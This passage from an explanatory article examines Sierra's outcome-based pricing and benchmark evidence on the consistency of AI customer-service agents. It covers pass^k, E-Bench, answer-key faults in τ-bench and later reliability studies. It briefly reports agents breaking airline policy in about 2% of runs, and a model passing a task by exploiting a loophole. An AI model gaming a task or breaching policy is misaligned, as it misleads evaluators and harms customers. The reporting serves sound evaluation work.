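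### Charging for outcomes

Sierra bases its fees on this definition, charging a client only when the agent completes a task. It calls this arrangement outcome-based pricing. Bavor told Sequoia's interviewers that this pricing aligned Sierra's interests with its clients', since a phone call to a human costs an average of $12 or $13 and a call that the agent settles costs far less. The outcome can also be a sale, as with one furniture retailer that pays Sierra a commission when the agent sells a premium delivery service.

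At the HLTH healthcare conference in November 2026, Bavor said Sierra earns a fee for outcomes such as a booked appointment, a referral, or a settled question about claims or benefits. Health Data Management quoted him as saying the company charges "if and only if that happens". His main example was an agent that contacted people overdue for a mammogram, asked when they were free, checked three nearby clinics, and followed up with an appointment and reminders. He said it had doubled the number of mammograms scheduled, but he didn't name the healthcare provider or say how many patients had the scan.

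A booking may not lead to a scan, according to Health Data Management, because the appointment may be in an inconvenient place, fall outside the patient's insurance cover, or need an order that another office hasn't sent. If an outreach effort went from 100 bookings and 80 scans to 200 bookings and 100 scans, bookings would double but scans would rise by only a quarter. The article suggests that a provider should count how many eligible patients the agent reached, how many accepted an appointment and how many had the scan. A contract could pay Sierra for each completed scan, but its income would then depend on clinics and insurers it doesn't control.

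Outcome-based pricing gives Sierra a reason to make its agents succeed more often, but the incentive weakens as the agents improve. Raising an agent's success rate from 98% to 99% halves the client's failures but increases Sierra's billable outcomes by only about 1%. Withholding a fee also does not compensate a client for a refund sent to the wrong person. If the contract counts any conversation that ends without a human as a billable outcome, Sierra could charge for that conversation too. A client that wants to pay for consistency would have to define the outcome as a correct one, check a random sample of the conversations it has paid for, and recover money for those the agent got wrong.

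## Whether later evidence supports him

Bavor made his case in 2024 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced. His warning about single successes has held up, because much stronger models still fail at tasks they have just done correctly, although such failures have probably become rarer. His remedy, an elaborate architecture, has held up less well, because models have improved so much on their own that it now looks most useful for long, complicated or tightly budgeted work.

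### Once in three tries, or every time

In July 2026 a team led by the Chinese company Tencent published *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a test with much longer tasks than a shoe return. *E-Bench* gave 11 language models 323 tasks in mock versions of a mobile game, a music service and a meeting scheduler. In one task the agent had to choose the participants, check their schedules, reserve a room, create the meeting, update calendars and set up a group chat. A program compares the final database with the correct one, as in τ-bench, and gives no partial credit. Each model attempted every task three times.

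In three tries at each task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on 83% of the tasks and every time on 58%. Those percentages work out to 186 tasks that it always completed, 55 that it never completed and 82 with mixed results. A tester who ran each of those 82 tasks only once would have seen about 47 successes, and could not have known from those runs that the model sometimes failed the same tasks.

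The 58% figure is pass^k with k set to 3. Comparing it with the 83% sets the worst of three tries against the best of three, so the gap is larger than the drop from the average success rate of 72%. E-Bench has no simulated customer and gives the agent the same written request each time, so the variation comes from the agent. In τ-bench, some of the variation comes from the customer's wording, so E-Bench is better evidence for Bavor's point about non-determinism.

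After one success at a task, GPT-5.5 had about an 88% chance of succeeding again, compared with 81% for GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks. The tests differ too much for the seven-point gap to measure progress. A typical meeting task needs 35 changes to the database, and the researchers discarded tasks that a weak model solved easily. A shop's returns agent would therefore probably do better than these scores suggest.

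Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found a similar gap on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four variants, which differ in wording, objects or layout. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five passed an average of 86% of families when passing required correct answers to all four variants on repeated attempts.

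This measure, family pass^4, builds on pass^k but is stricter, because the model must answer different questions correctly as well as repeats of the same one. Assuming the exponent means four attempts at each variant, a model needs 16 right answers to pass a family. A model that got each answer right 97% of the time, independently, would pass only 61% of families. The actual average was 86%, which means that errors cluster in certain families, much as GPT-4o's failures clustered in certain retail tasks.

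The exam is weaker evidence about customer service, because its questions involve no tools, policy or conversation. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the questions include an image, and that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the scores would be higher on ordinary easy questions.

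The exam does show that the gap between passing a family at least once and passing it every time shrinks as models improve. It was 80 points for the least consistent of the 18 models and under 8 for the most consistent. The best model was GPT-6.2 Astra, which passed 92.4% of families, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Other developers have also taken up pass^k. In a post on τ-bench's influence, Sierra wrote that the model cards Anthropic publishes with its new models discuss the measure, and that researchers had adapted the test's design to hospital records. But in 2026 Rabanser and colleagues still complained that agent benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from a single run.

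### Better models or better architecture

Bavor told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that companies needed much more sophisticated architectures because models on their own did so badly on τ-bench. That reason soon weakened as scores rose. GPT-4o completed 61% of retail trials in June 2024, and within about a year the best models were completing more than 80%, according to Sierra's post. Sierra also reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored highly inside a "minimal" scaffold (the software around the model), and suggested that simple designs with powerful models can make better decisions, which is close to the opposite of Bavor's conclusion. Sierra added that even the best models struggled to repeat their successes, but its only figure for this was the 25% from 2024.

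Part of the rise may come from memorisation, because τ-bench is public and models may have seen its policies during training. When Shi and colleagues reused the airline and retail tasks in 2026, they replaced every number and rule in the policies to stop AI systems from recalling them. They reported far less memorisation of the newer telecom and banking material, which implies that they saw some memorisation of the older policies.

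Sierra's later versions of the test are harder. In τ²-bench, from June 2025, the customer has to act too, for example by turning on data roaming while the agent explains how. τ³-bench, which Sierra released in March 2026, added spoken conversations and a large collection of documents for a fictional financial company. According to ZenML (2026), a summary by a software company, the collection has 698 documents, and the average task draws on 18.6 of them and needs 9.5 tool calls. GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of these tasks in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% by May. Both scores are pass^1, so they show that newer models did better but not whether they became more consistent.

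By September 2026 Sierra treated the question of whether a model could act as a reliable customer-service agent as settled. Its *Hyper-𝜏-bench* says the company built τ-bench to answer that question and adds, "That's table stakes now," meaning that reliable service has become a basic expectation. Sierra offered no measurement to support this, and clients can expect reliability without getting it. The wording still matters because Sierra had asked whether a model could do the job, and in 2024 Bavor's answer was that a model alone could not.

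Sierra said the harder question was who builds the agent. On its new benchmark for this, hyper-τ-bench (Shi and colleagues' τ^τ-Bench), the best automated set-up scored 23.9% and an engineer working with a leading model scored 82.2%.

Banking accounts for most of the gap. It makes up 35 of the 53 building tasks, and the best automated set-up, Claude Opus 5 in the coding tool Claude Code, scored 5.9% on them. It averaged 59% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The banking rules contain 2,969 facts, compared with 155 or fewer in each of the other areas. In the largest banking tasks, the AI systems searched by keyword, opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files, and built their agents from what they found. The researchers ran each set-up only once per task, so the results don't show whether it would build an equally good agent the next time.

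A fair test of Bavor's claim would keep the model the same and change what surrounds it. Zheng and colleagues came close to this when they reran E-Bench with one extra tool, which let the agent write and run short programs. Instead of making dozens of separate calls to look through a music library, a model could write a loop that did it all at once. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 completed three times out of three rose from 51% to 69%. Across all 11 models the average rose from 36% to 46%. (The published percentages for the second run mostly fit a set of 284 tasks, not 323, so a slightly different mix may explain part of the gain.)

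So the surrounding software can make the same model more consistent. But the extra tool is a modest addition, far simpler than Agent OS, which has many models and supervisors. It also helped least with tasks that depended on an exact limit or threshold. Those are the E-Bench tasks most like applying a 30-day return rule, which Bavor would put into ordinary code anyway.

The strongest evidence for more ambitious engineering comes from banking. The engineer's agents passed 79.8% of the banking conversations in hyper-τ-bench within a cost limit, roughly twice GPT-5.5's score on τ³-bench's financial documents. The comparison is loose, because the engineer had newer models to choose from and knew in advance which rules mattered. But sorting out a client's rules before an agent talks to customers is much of Sierra's work. A company with a short returns policy and a generous budget needs this work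 less.

### Errors in the answer key

All these scores depend on correct answer keys, and many of τ-bench's were wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, part of a university leaderboard for AI agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. A companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, describes them. Some keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others require the agent to break the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a flight it isn't allowed to cancel, so an agent that follows the policy fails. Several task descriptions are ambiguous, and some tasks refer to dates that have already passed, which makes the customer's request impossible. Sierra wrote in its 2024 announcement, *Benchmarking AI agents*, that its researchers verified each task before adding it.

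Bavor quoted GPT-4o's airline score of 35%, or about 18 tasks out of 50. If all 18 were among the 26 sound tasks, GPT-4o completed 69% of those, nearly twice the figure he gave. Its true score on the sound tasks is probably lower, because agents can pass some of the faulty ones. The best agent on Princeton's leaderboard scores 58% on all 50 tasks, more than the 52% it could get from the sound tasks alone. On the 26 sound tasks, the best score is 83%.

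The effect on pass^k depends on the kind of fault. Imagine an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on any properly written task:

| State of the 50 airline tasks | pass^1 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 sound | 95% | 66% |
| 24 have a wrong key that the agent never matches | 49% | 34% |
| 24 are ambiguous, and the agent passes them half the time | 73% | 35% |

Wrong answer keys lower both scores by the same proportion, so the agent looks bad but no less consistent, and the drop from one score to the other stays at 30%. Ambiguous tasks increase the drop to 53%, which makes the agent look erratic even though it is exactly as dependable as before. An answer key that requires a forbidden cancellation is worse still, because an agent that sometimes breaks the rules will outscore one that never does.

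When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for every kind of model, but consistency didn't reliably improve. This is roughly what we'd expect if wrong answer keys were the main problem, because their measure counts an agent as fully consistent on a task it always fails.

None of this overturns Bavor's better-known figures, the fall from 61% to 25%, because they came from the retail tasks and Princeton's list covers only the airline tasks. The retail tasks have faults too, but Sierra's researchers blamed the customer's instruction for only four of the 40 failures they read.

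Sierra has publicly asked for corrections to τ-bench. For τ²-bench, it stopped relying on handwritten scenarios and used a program that builds tasks from small actions it can verify. This should prevent impossible requests and mistyped keys. But at least one doubtful case remained, a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding a loophole.

### What pass^k leaves out

An agent that refunds the wrong person and an agent that forgets to mention a price both score zero on a τ-bench trial. Pass^k can't distinguish them, and it gives no hint of whether either agent knew that something was wrong. Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure these things separately, with twelve measures in four groups:

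- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- **Robustness** is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when a tool fails, a database changes its format or someone rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability** is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm that does.

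The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that failed a fifth of the time. Afterwards they asked each agent how confident it was and had another model judge any broken rules.

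They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

The top agent on Princeton's leaderboard for the sound airline tasks succeeded in 83% of trials, and its consistency score of 0.77 corresponds to 20 of the 26 tasks ending the same way in all five runs. (The leaderboard appears to use an earlier formula than the paper's.) Its pass^5 must therefore lie between 65% and 77%. The second-ranked agent succeeded in 78% of trials but was consistent on only 13 tasks, fewer than an agent that succeeded in 59%. With only 26 tasks, different results on one or two can change these rankings.

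The same top agent kept 93% of its accuracy when the researchers reworded the instructions and 97% when tools failed. Across the models, rewording generally caused more trouble than tool failures, which supports Bavor's worry that customers may say anything in any way. Sierra already uses simulated customers to test how its agents handle varied wording, and its platform can switch models when a supplier fails.

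Safety scores can make an agent look safer than it is. The top agent scored 0.99 but broke a rule in about 2% of its runs, and the average breach was moderately severe. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breaches for every model. If the 2% rate held across Guardian's planned million calls a year, there would be about 20,000 breaches. Sierra considers severity when deciding which errors to tolerate, but pass^k doesn't measure it.

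Nothing Bavor has described clearly corresponds to an agent's confidence, which matters for deciding when it should hand a customer to a person. The top agent's overall confidence was close to its actual success rate. But when the researchers paired a success with a failure, the agent had been more confident about the success only 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its confidence was therefore a rough guide to how often it failed, but a weak guide to which attempts failed. A company that used low confidence to decide which conversations to hand over would send staff many that were going well and miss many that weren't.

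Each test ran the models in one simple setup, so these results can't show how Sierra's agents would score. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could require minimum scores for consistency and predictability before a customer-service agent leaves its pilot. Like Bavor, they don't say what the minimums should be. They note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, a target that applies only to the worst kind of failure.
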